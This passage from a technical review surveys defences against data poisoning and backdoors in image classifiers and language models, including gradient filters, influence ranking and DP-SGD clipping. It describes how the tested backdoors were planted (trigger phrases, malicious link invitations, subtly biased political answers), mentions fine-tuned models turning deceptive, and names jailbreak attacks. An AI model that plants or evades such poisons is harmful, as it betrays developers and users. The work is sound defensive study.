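In a test on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed at or below 0.02% for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3, but rose to 2.70% at 0.7, when the filter accepted more images with wrong labels. Most of the protection came from other parts of the system. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the complete system reduced attack success from 27.54% with no defence to 0.08%. Without the relabelling step, attack success was 0.14%, a difference well within the variation between three training runs. Relabelling also had little effect on accuracy.

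Although Lin and colleagues describe this as a gradient test, it is almost the same as comparing features. The gradients cover only one row of the last layer's weights, the row for the predicted label $y'$. By the formula for the last layer, the gradient for that row is

$$g = (p_{y'} - 1)\,h$$

where $h$ is the list of features that enters the layer. The factor $p_{y'}-1$ is a single negative number. Cosine similarity removes its size, and its sign cancels because the reference gradient has a negative factor too. What remains is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features.

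The cancellation applies to any detector that uses only the direction of a single row. Such a detector discards the gradient's size, which contains all the information about how badly the model predicts the example. The direction of a gradient that covers every row contains more information because it also depends on how the prediction error is divided among the classes.

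## Detection experiments on language-model fine-tuning data

The output layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so the layer's gradient on a training example shows which tokens of the answer the model failed to predict. Two filters, GraCeFul and GradSentry, use this gradient to find poisons in fine-tuning data, the smaller, more specialised datasets that developers use to train an existing model further. Both filters stopped nearly every attack in their published tests, but every poisoned answer in those tests ended with the same words. Gradient methods have been less reliable against poisons without fixed wording, and most need an example of the bad behaviour to compare against.

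### Clustering gradients before fine-tuning

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) designed GraCeFul for a developer who unknowingly downloads a question-answering dataset that an attacker has poisoned. They poisoned 10% of the examples in four datasets, which had between 3,401 and 5,000 training questions each. The trigger was a set of four rare letter combinations, an irrelevant sentence about watching a film, or a pair of common words in different parts of the prompt. They kept the correct answer in each poisoned example but added an invitation to click a malicious link.

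GraCeFul has five steps:

1. Compute the output layer's gradient for each example separately, before any fine-tuning.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, and keep only the 1/64 of the result with the lowest frequencies.
3. Reduce what remains to 32 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the examples vary most.
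4. Divide the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity.
5. Discard the smaller cluster.

The reduction matters because these gradients are large. Llama-2-7B, one of the two models in the experiments, has an output layer with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so each gradient contains 131 million numbers. The second step reduces this to about two million.

Wu and colleagues chose the cosine transform because earlier work had found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks at low frequencies. In its standard form, the transform is a rotation, which preserves the length of every gradient and the angle between any two, so any separation between poisoned and clean gradients must already exist before the transform is applied. The transform only determines which part of the gradients GraCeFul keeps.

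Gradient length can still affect the clusters even though cosine similarity ignores it, because PCA normally subtracts the average gradient first. Suppose two gradients point the same way and have lengths of 1 and 10, while the average gradient has a length of 5 in that direction. Subtracting the average leaves −4 and 5, which point in opposite directions.

The experiments combined three attacks, four datasets and two seven-billion-parameter models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% to 99% of the time. GraCeFul reduced the success rate to zero in all 24 combinations, and accuracy fell by at most three percentage points.

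On three of the datasets, GraCeFul detected at least 97.8% of the poisons. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, it detected 87% to 89%. With the rare-word trigger and Llama-2-7B, it missed 43 of the 340 WebQA poisons and, judging by the published scores, removed no clean examples. The remaining poisons made up 1.4% of the filtered data, too few to create a working backdoor.

CUBE, an older method that clusters the model's internal representations instead of its gradients, found every poisoned example in the Llama-2-7B tests but also discarded many clean ones. As a result, accuracy on WebQA fell by 8 to 9 points, compared with less than 2 points for GraCeFul.

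The choice of layer also made a large difference. When Wu and colleagues used gradients from the first layer of Llama-2-7B instead of the output layer, the attacks on one dataset still succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer.

### Scoring one gradient at a time

GraCeFul always discards the smaller of two clusters, so it deletes examples even when the data are clean. It would also keep the poisoned examples if they outnumbered the clean ones. *GradSentry* avoids both problems by scoring each gradient separately by how evenly it is spread over its components.

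The method takes the first eighth of the output-layer gradient's rows and columns and applies singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as a sum of simple components at right angles to one another, each with a strength called a singular value. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$, converts them to shares of their total, and computes the entropy of the shares:

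$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

Dividing by $\log 16$ puts the score between 0, when one component has all the strength, and 1, when all 16 are equally strong.

A concentrated gradient might have singular values of 8, 1 and 1, with the other thirteen equal to zero. Their shares of the total are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.639. Dividing by $\log 16$, or 2.773, gives a score of 0.23. A more even gradient might have eight singular values of 1 and eight of zero. Each non-zero share is then 1/8, the entropy is $\log 8$, or 2.079, and the score is 0.75.

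Multiplying the concentrated gradient by ten changes its singular values to 80, 10 and 10. The shares are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is still 0.23. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, rises from 8.1 to 81.2. The even gradient has a norm of 2.8 but a much higher score, so GradSentry would rank it as more suspicious.

To set the threshold, GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and looks for a dip between a low-scoring group and a high-scoring one. If there is no clear dip, it uses 0.7. It removes every example above the threshold.

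The main tests used Llama-2-7B and the same four datasets, again with 10% of the examples poisoned. They included a fourth attack, triggered by biblical style rather than a particular word or sentence. GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and none of the attacks succeeded after filtering.

GradSentry was less precise on WebQA. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was between 70% and 73% there, compared with about 94% for GraCeFul. On the other three datasets, GradSentry's F1 score was at least 97%. The table converts the published scores for the rare-word attack into numbers of examples.

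| Dataset | Poisons | Clean examples | Poisons missed by GraCeFul | Clean examples removed by GraCeFul | Poisons missed by GradSentry | Clean examples removed by GradSentry | Clean examples removed by CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 340 | 3,061 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 271 | 620 |
| FreebaseQA | 500 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1,521 |
| CoQA | 500 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1,991 |
| NQ | 500 | 4,500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 413 |

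On WebQA, GradSentry removed 271 clean examples and caught 39 poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed. Those 39 were too few to create a backdoor, so catching them brought no measurable benefit in this test. Removing the clean examples also did little harm, since the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as one trained without a filter.

GradSentry has a clearer advantage when the developer doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned. Its recall stayed at 100% for poison shares from 1% to 90%. When more than half of the examples were poisoned, its average F1 score was 98.8%, while GraCeFul and CUBE scored 50% or less. On data with no poisons, GraCeFul discarded 48% of WebQA and between 4% and 22% of each of the other datasets. GradSentry discarded 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the others.

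The automatic threshold did not work for every layer. For one set of weights in the middle of the network, the best possible threshold gave an F1 score of 95%, but the automatic one flagged nearly the whole dataset. The gradients there did separate poisoned from clean examples, but a developer without labels for the poisoned examples would not have known where to set the threshold.

### The repeated malicious answer

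To explain its results, *GradSentry* suggests that a poison spreads the gradient over more directions because it must both preserve the model's normal behaviour and teach the link between trigger and response. But the length of the answers could also explain much of the difference.

The output-layer gradient is a sum of one outer product per predicted token, so it can't have more non-zero components than there are tokens. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer with $T$ tokens can score at most

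$$\frac{\log T}{\log 16}$$

for $T$ up to 16. Clean answers in the four datasets average about 5 tokens, according to Wu and colleagues, and a 5-token answer can't score above 0.58, whatever it contains. A score above 0.7 requires at least 7 tokens. The malicious invitation adds roughly a dozen, which raises the limit for most poisoned answers to 1.

A long clean answer might therefore be mistaken for a poisoned one. WebQA questions often have several correct answers, and the training prompt asks for all of them, so some clean answers are probably much longer than average. This may be why GradSentry made most of its mistakes on that dataset. A test with clean and poisoned answers of equal length would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor.

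The repeated wording should help GraCeFul too. Before fine-tuning, the model is unlikely to predict the invitation, and its large errors on those words affect the same rows of the output-layer gradient for every poisoned example. This would give the poisoned examples a shared gradient direction even when their questions and correct answers are unrelated.

Other results suggest that the filters detect the answer more than the trigger. GradSentry reliably detected examples with the Bible-style trigger, which has no fixed words, because the malicious answer stayed the same. Gradients from layers near the output worked best in both papers. In the GradSentry paper's own tests against an attacker who knew the method, recall stayed at 100%, but the attacker kept the invitation, whose words dominate the gradient, according to the paper.

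In these experiments, a developer could have found every poisoned example by searching the answers for the repeated phrase. The results show that gradients can reveal such a pattern without anyone specifying it in advance. They provide little evidence about whether this would work for an attack whose bad answers all differ.

### Poisons without a fixed answer

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested a backdoor with more varied answers. In a set of 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, they added "TY" to the start of 250 prompts and changed the sentiment of the corresponding answers. They fine-tuned three language models on the data, and the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in each.

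The task was to start from a bad answer and rank the training examples by their influence on it. Two of the methods were TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients, and LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that uses cosine similarity and so ignores the length of the gradients. Since 5% of the examples were poisoned, about 5% of the top examples in a random ranking would have been poisons, whatever the cutoff.

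Neither LESS nor TracIn did much better than that. Depending on the model, poisons made up 5% to 8% of the 250 examples that LESS ranked highest and 5% to 7% of TracIn's top 250. LESS did somewhat better in its top ten, where up to 24% were poisons on average, but only 6% were on one model.

Both methods were better at finding poisons with more distinctive content. In a second dataset, 250 of the 5,000 examples contained openly harmful answers. These examples made up 90% to 98% of LESS's ten highest-ranked examples and 4% to 34% of TracIn's. In a third dataset, 100 of the 1,000 examples falsely gave sodium as the answer to questions about silver. These made up 72% to 94% of TracIn's top ten and 36% to 55% of LESS's.

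Discarding gradient size therefore helped with one kind of poison but may have hurt with another. LESS also adjusts the gradients in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Answer length may also have affected the results, because Li and colleagues found that shorter answers tend to have larger gradients.

Their own method, RepT, found nearly all the poisoned examples in the backdoor test. It uses gradients with respect to the model's internal representation rather than its parameters, as Yuan and colleagues did for images. For each training example, RepT combines the gradient at the first token of the answer with the representation of the last token of the prompt, then compares the result with the same combination for the bad answer. Part of its success may come from the representation, because both the poisoned prompts and the test prompt contained "TY".

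In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) studied poisons that had no fixed answer or artificial trigger. They added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 high-quality instructions. One answer listed two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives and their aims, but added that critics thought they might be more about appearances than change. After training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B gave considerably more negative responses on both subjects.

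To find the responsible examples, Panda and colleagues selected ten two-option questions on each subject from an existing dataset and treated the negative option as the answer under investigation. LESS compares the gradients of these questions with those of each training example at many checkpoints and averages the results. The new method, f-INE, uses the whole distribution of similarities. At each of 100 checkpoints, it computes the questions' similarity to a batch that contains the training example and to a batch that doesn't. It then measures how easily the two sets of similarities can be told apart.

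For any threshold between the sets, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the shares of each that fall on the wrong side. The influence score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the threshold misclassifies 16% of each set, $\mu$ is about 2, as it would be for two bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the score with the largest absolute value.

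More than 60% of the Biden poisons appeared in the top 20% of the f-INE ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. For example, LESS missed a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood, ending with doubts about the unity he preaches. LESS scored it 0.04 because the average similarities with and without the story were almost the same. f-INE scored it 2.64 and placed it in the top 10% because the distributions of these similarities differed at their upper ends.

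f-INE's scores also varied much less between training runs. Even so, the top 20% of the data contains more than 200 examples, of which only about 30 would be Biden poisons. A developer who removed all of them would discard about six other examples for every such poison and still leave up to 20 of the 50 in the data. Ranking by f-INE could make a manual review more efficient, but it isn't precise enough for automatic removal in this case.

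### Influence in poisoned summaries

The methods in the previous section need an example of the unwanted behaviour. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) try to avoid this requirement by assuming that effective poisons must have an unusually strong influence on the model. They tested this on models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reversed the sentiment of the original text, contained toxic language, changed a fact, or introduced a bias against a social group.

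One detection method first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data. It then estimates how much each training example affects the loss on 1,000 clean documents, using a dot product of gradients corrected for the curvature of the loss. Unlike cosine similarity, this score depends on the norm of the training example's gradient. The method ranks examples by the absolute value of the score and flags the top 20% as suspects.

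The results support the assumption that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradient norms. With 10% of the data poisoned, the 20% of examples with the largest norms contained between 71% and 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack. The top 10% contained between 53% and 69%. Random selections of the same sizes would have captured, on average, 20% and 10% of the poisons.

Between 14% and 29% of the poisons therefore had too little influence to be flagged as suspicious. Sentiment reversals were the easiest to find, and biased descriptions, which changed only a few words, were the hardest. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisons over different levels of influence, the detector's reported recall fell from 90% to 74%.

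The poisons may have kept a strong influence after training because the model couldn't predict them from a simple pattern. Hammoudeh and Lowd's backdoor poisons shared such a pattern, and the gradients of those poisons soon shrank. A summary that reverses the sentiment of its document has no trigger from which the model could predict the reversal, and it contradicts the clean examples much as a wrong label does.

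Influence alone would also produce many false alarms. If 1,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, flagging the top 20% by influence would give 2,000 suspects, of which at most 860 would be poisons. Thota and Nilizadeh reduce the false alarms with classifiers that check each suspect for reversed sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and social bias. These checks raised precision to between 86% and 96%, but they match the four attacks in the experiments, so another kind of poison could have a strong influence and still pass all four.

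The paper's recall figures are hard to reconcile with its account of the method. The checks can only remove suspects from the list, so the final recall should be no higher than the share of poisons in the top 20%. For biased summaries and the model Vicuna-13B, that share was 71%, but the reported recall is 84%. Reported recall exceeds this limit for every model and attack in the results. If the figures count only poisons already on the list of suspects, the overall recall would be between about 60% and 80%.

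After detection, the method takes gradient steps that increase the loss on the flagged examples, so that the model unlearns them. By the paper's measure, this removed 85% of the poisoned behaviour on average and barely changed the quality of other summaries. Retraining without the poisoned examples removed all of the poisoned behaviour.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Training data can damage a model without an attacker or any openly harmful text. Earlier research found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could also become deceptive or give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) investigated whether gradients could connect the insecure code to these behaviours.

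The researchers used two models that others had already fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the answers that were clearly harmful. They compared the gradients of these answers with those of 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. Each example's score was the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers.

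The score separated insecure from secure code with a ROC-AUC of 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The Mistral result is striking because the code and the harmful answers had little visible content in common.

The connection was weak or absent in the original models, before they were trained on the insecure code, with a ROC-AUC of 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. A developer could not have relied on this score to remove the insecure code before training, even if they already had the harmful answers. The score is better suited to investigating a model that has already become misaligned.

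The result also depended on which model computed the gradients. The ROC-AUC was 0.832 when the fine-tuned Mistral model processed Qwen's harmful answers, but 0.247 when the fine-tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's. In the second case, secure code usually received the higher score, so a filter based on that ranking would have removed mostly secure examples.

### Removing data that resembles unsafe answers

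Reddy and colleagues also applied the idea to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for teaching language models to follow instructions, which nobody had poisoned. They compared the examples' gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset to find ordinary examples that might make a model less safe. The filter therefore needs many known bad outputs, although they don't have to come from the model being trained.

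Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters. To make the calculation feasible, they used only the model's last four blocks of layers and a compressed format. They grouped the unsafe answers into clusters and scored each Tulu example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. They then removed the 20% with the highest scores, about 188,000 examples, and named the remaining data SafeTulu.

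Reddy and colleagues then trained four larger models on SafeTulu and tried to make them comply with harmful requests. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that weakens the model's refusal when added to a request. The other, ActorBreaker, approaches the harmful subject gradually over a conversation. The table shows the attacks' average success rates from three training runs. For comparison, they also trained models on all the data and on versions with a different 20% removed. A language model judging harmful content selected what to remove in one version, and an older gradient method did so in another.

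| Model | Attack | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | Older gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | GCG | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GCG | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | GCG | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | ActorBreaker | 43.0% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
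| Llama 3.2 1B | ActorBreaker | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | ActorBreaker | 47.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ActorBreaker | 41.7% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 37.7% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate in all eight comparisons. For the three smaller models, it reduced GCG's success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points and ActorBreaker's by 3 to 7 points compared with training on all the data. The models were still far from safe, since ActorBreaker succeeded more than a third of the time against each of them.

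Across six tests of general knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, programming and medicine, no model's average score fell by more than one point. Some of Qwen's scores rose considerably, but its results after training on all the data varied widely between runs, and random removal produced similar gains on several tests. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than four points in either direction, so the models did not become safer simply by refusing more often.

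The gradient filter removed different examples from those a human reader would probably choose. The language-model judge removed about 15.5% of each of three sets of mathematics problems, while the gradient filter removed 8% of one and 19% of another. In the set where it removed 8%, the filter was 1.7 times as likely to remove an example containing Python error messages as an average example. Reddy and colleagues found only a correlation, so they don't claim that such features make a model less safe.

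Some of the removed examples probably made the models safer. The filter discarded about 40% of two subsets that include refusals of harmful requests, twice the overall rate. One removed example was a refusal to help with illegal pornography. A refusal and a harmful answer can have similar gradients if they respond to similar prompts, even though they teach opposite behaviour.

The share of data removed needs careful testing because removing too much can eliminate the safety benefit. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG attack's success rate fell from 38% to 35% when the filter removed 5% of the data, to 34% at 10% and to 30% at 20%, but it rose to 39% when the filter removed 40%.

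## Experiments that limit gradient size instead of removing examples

If poisons work because of their large gradients, shrinking those gradients should weaken an attack, even if the developer can't tell which examples are poisoned. Hong and colleagues tested this idea with an approach they call gradient shaping, which keeps every training example but limits how far each one can move the model's parameters. They used differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a method originally meant to stop a trained model from revealing information about individual training examples.

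### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step by adding a limit and some noise:

1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, without changing its direction. This is clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the number of examples and take a step against the result.

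For a batch of $m$ examples with gradients $g_i$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \xi\right)$$

With a limit of $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has norm 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Each entry of the noise $\xi$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.

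Suppose a batch contains nine clean examples and one poisoned example, and all their gradients lie along a single line. Six of the clean gradients are +1 and three are −1, so they add up to +3. The poisoned example's gradient is −10. The average is (3 − 10)/10 = −0.7, and the step goes in the direction the attacker wants. Clipping each gradient to a maximum norm of 1 leaves the clean gradients unchanged and shortens the poisoned one to −1. The average becomes (3 − 1)/10 = +0.2, and the step goes in the direction set by the clean data.

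If five poisons, each with a gradient of −1, replace the single one, the average over the 14 examples is (3 − 5)/14 = −0.14, which again has the sign the attacker wants. Clipping at 1 changes nothing, because no gradient is longer than 1. A lower limit wouldn't help either. Clipping at 0.5 would halve every gradient and bring the average to −0.07, which is still negative.

Noise can hide the influence of a small group of poisons, but it also hides the influence of the clean data. With $C$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, the noise vector in a model with 10,000 parameters has a length of about 100, while the sum of ten clipped gradients has a length of at most 10. Much of the noise cancels out over many steps, but it still tends to lower accuracy.

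Clipping also makes it possible to prove limits on how much an attack can change a model. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, 2024) compute a range for each parameter that is guaranteed to contain its final value, whatever an attacker does with a given number of examples. The method requires clipping if the attacker can add arbitrary examples, because a single unclipped gradient could have any length. When each gradient is clipped to a norm of at most $C$, the poisons in a batch of $m$ examples contribute at most $kC/m$ to the average gradient, where $k$ is the number of poisons.

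### Indiscriminate attacks

Hong and colleagues first tried clipping against the two indiscriminate attacks on their classifier of dresses and coats. A clipping limit of 4 reduced the accuracy lost to random label flips from 2.8% to 1.1%. (All accuracy losses from this paper are percentages of the clean model's accuracy.) Tighter limits of 1 and 0.1 did not do better, and adding noise to the clipped gradients increased the accuracy loss.

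The earlier calculation for flipped labels, in which the model's error was 0.29 on correctly labelled pictures and 0.71 on flipped ones, helps explain why clipping worked. Suppose clipping has the effect of capping every error at 0.3. Correctly labelled pictures make up 71% of the data and flipped ones 29%, so training settles where

$$0.71 \times (1-p) = 0.29 \times 0.3$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This gives $p \approx 0.88$, up from 0.71. The model has become more confident in the correct label, but the flipped pictures still hold it back. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) reports an earlier finding of the same kind: clipping parameter gradients does not make a linear model robust to wrong labels, because outliers continue to influence it.

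Clipping failed against the stronger attack, designed by Steinhardt and colleagues. Limits between 4 and 8 did not reduce the damage, and a limit of 2 increased the loss of accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%. With a limit of 4, the average magnitude ratio rose from 2.497 to 3.645, which means that the poisons' average gradient became longer relative to the clean average. Hong and colleagues inferred from this rise that clipping had made the poisons' gradients smaller and reduced their influence, but the ratio alone can't show whether either average shrank, and the attack did as much damage as before.

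The composition of the poisons offers a better explanation. They were 3,970 copies of one picture of a coat and 350 copies of two pictures of dresses. During training, the classifier was right about more than 90% of these poisons but less than 80% of the clean pictures. With random flips, it was right about fewer than 30% of the poisons. The optimised poisons therefore seem to have relied on their number and the shared direction of their gradients, like the five short gradients above. A tight limit may even have helped the attacker by shortening the gradients of misclassified clean pictures, which were counteracting the poisons.

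A developer could not have predicted this difference from the magnitude ratios, which were almost identical for the two attacks in ordinary training. Clipping still helped against only the random flips. To find out whether an attack depends on gradient length, a developer has to change the length rather than only measure it.

### Targeted attacks

Clipping was more effective against an attacker with a single poison. Hong and colleagues chose 100 inputs to attack and tried up to 100 candidate poisons for each. They counted an attack as successful if any candidate made the model misclassify the chosen input at any point during retraining. For a linear model trained on the Purchase-100 shopping records, a clipping limit of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33% and lowered the model's accuracy by less than 10%.

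The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. For a small neural network trained on FashionMNIST, a gradient limit of 1 reduced the attack's success rate to 1.33% and accuracy by 4%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.1 reduced the success rate from 50% to 21% and accuracy by 48%.

When the attacker could use several poisons on the Purchase-100 model, clipping alone never brought the success rate below 94%. But as the clipping limit fell from 8 to 0.1, the average number of poisons needed for a successful attack rose from 1.08 to 5.43, and the model lost only 1.1% of its accuracy. The number of poisons rose only fivefold while the limit fell by a factor of 80, probably because clipping also shortened the clean gradients.

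Stopping these attacks required adding noise, which greatly reduced the models' accuracy. With a limit of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the success rate against the linear model fell to 7.14%, and the successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost 74.8% of its accuracy. For a small neural network, a multiplier of 1 stopped every attack, but the network lost 61.2% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues attribute the losses to noise that stays the same size while the gradients shrink during training. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient norm, although DP-SGD would then lose its privacy guarantee.

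Another of their experiments suggests that shortening the poison's gradient doesn't fully explain how DP-SGD works. They trained a Purchase-100 model with DP-SGD on clean data, then retrained it on poisoned data without clipping or noise. The single-poison attack succeeded 16.67% of the time, compared with 17.81% when they used DP-SGD only for the poisoned retraining. Retraining without clipping or noise did not limit the poison's gradient, so the protection in that case must have come from the model's starting parameters.

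Yang and colleagues later compared how well DP-SGD and their own defence, EPIC, protect against the gradient matching attack on CIFAR-10. The EPIC results here are for its mildest setting.

| Training length | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 epochs | None | 25% | 92.48% |
| 40 epochs | DP-SGD | 2% | 70.34% |
| 40 epochs | EPIC | 2.7% | 90.92% |
| 200 epochs | None | 45% | 94.95% |
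| 200 epochs | DP-SGD | 2% | 80.71% |
| 200 epochs | EPIC | 2.3% | 92.50% |

DP-SGD stopped nearly every attack, but the network's error rate roughly quadrupled in both training runs. The defense's success is weak evidence that the poisons had large gradients, since gradient matching doesn't require large gradients, and a network that learns less from all its data may also learn less from the poisons. Only measuring individual gradients before clipping could show whether the poisons' gradients were unusually large.

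### Separating clipping from noise

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) tested noise and clipping separately in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* They trained logistic regression models to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, and replaced five training images with mislabeled copies of a test image. Their vulnerability score, based on the loss on that test image, is 0 if the defended model does as well as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it does as badly as an ordinary model trained on the poisoned data.

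One experiment added noise without clipping, using a privacy method that adds a random term to the training objective. The median vulnerability score was between 9 and 27, and was highest with the strongest privacy setting. The noise made predictions worse with or without poisons, especially on the test images that were easiest to attack.

Clipping without noise gave mixed results. With limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the clipped model was less vulnerable than an ordinary one for 45%, 60% and 50% of the test images, respectively. With the tightest limit, 0.05, it was less vulnerable for fewer than a quarter of the images, and accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.0%. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that the earlier successes of DP-SGD probably came from clipping, not privacy.

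Noise did help in a test on text classifiers. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) put a trigger phrase at the start of less than 0.5% of the training texts and gave those texts a false label. For one small network that sorted encyclopedia entries by topic, clipping alone reduced attack success from 94.9% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.5%. BERT, an early language model, was harder to protect. The table shows attack success against BERT with clipping alone, noise alone, and both together at the same settings.

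| Task | Clipping only | Noise only | Both | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 86.8% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 99.2% |
| Types of question | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 87.4% |

On the encyclopedia task, neither measure had much effect alone, but together they more than halved the attack's success without reducing accuracy. Clipping alone should have been enough if the trigger had worked only because a few gradients were very long.

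### Newer models and larger numbers of poisons

More recent experiments have found that DP-SGD can stop some backdoors with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The number $\varepsilon$ describes the strength of DP-SGD's privacy guarantee. Changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and usually requires more noise.

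Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, retrained the final layers of a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10. They added a trigger patch to 10% of the images in one class (about 500) and changed their labels. With $\varepsilon$ at 2, DP-SGD held attack success to 1% or less, and accuracy was 88.67%, compared with 91.24% for ordinary training. The protection weakened as the number of poisoned images grew, and it also depended on the clipping limit, the learning rate and the optimiser. Razmi and colleagues believe this dependence explains why earlier studies disagreed.

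In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on 67,349 training examples to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each poisoned example had a false label and the letters "cf" inserted at a random position.

| Poisons | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Attack success, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Accuracy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Accuracy, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
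|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

A model trained normally on clean data had an accuracy of 95.8%, so the weaker privacy setting lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. It almost completely stopped an attack with 67 poisoned examples but gave almost no protection against one with 3,367. A simpler defence called ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, kept attack success between about 7% and 8% regardless of the number of poisoned examples. The trigger was easy for ONION to detect because it was meaningless.

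Waheed and colleagues point out that a privacy guarantee weakens as the number of poisons grows. For $k$ poisons, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, five poisons could make an outcome about 148 times as likely. For the attack with 67 poisons, the factor is about $10^{29}$, which is too large to rule anything out, so the guarantee can't explain why DP-SGD stopped that attack. Their other explanation is more convincing. Thousands of poisons share a gradient direction, and limiting each one's gradient does not limit their combined effect.

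*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes poisons that make a language model memorise private records the attacker has never seen. The attack still worked against DP-SGD with clipping and the usual amounts of noise.

### Clipping without noise

Clipping by itself does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, Nobile and Grohs (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 without privacy noise and got better results by clipping each example's gradient than with ordinary training.

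Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, found a similar benefit when fine-tuning language models without back-propagation. Their training method moves all the parameters slightly in a random direction, then the opposite way, and records how much each example's loss changes. It clips these changes before averaging them. On average, this multiplies an example's gradient $g$ by

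$$h = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right) - 1$$

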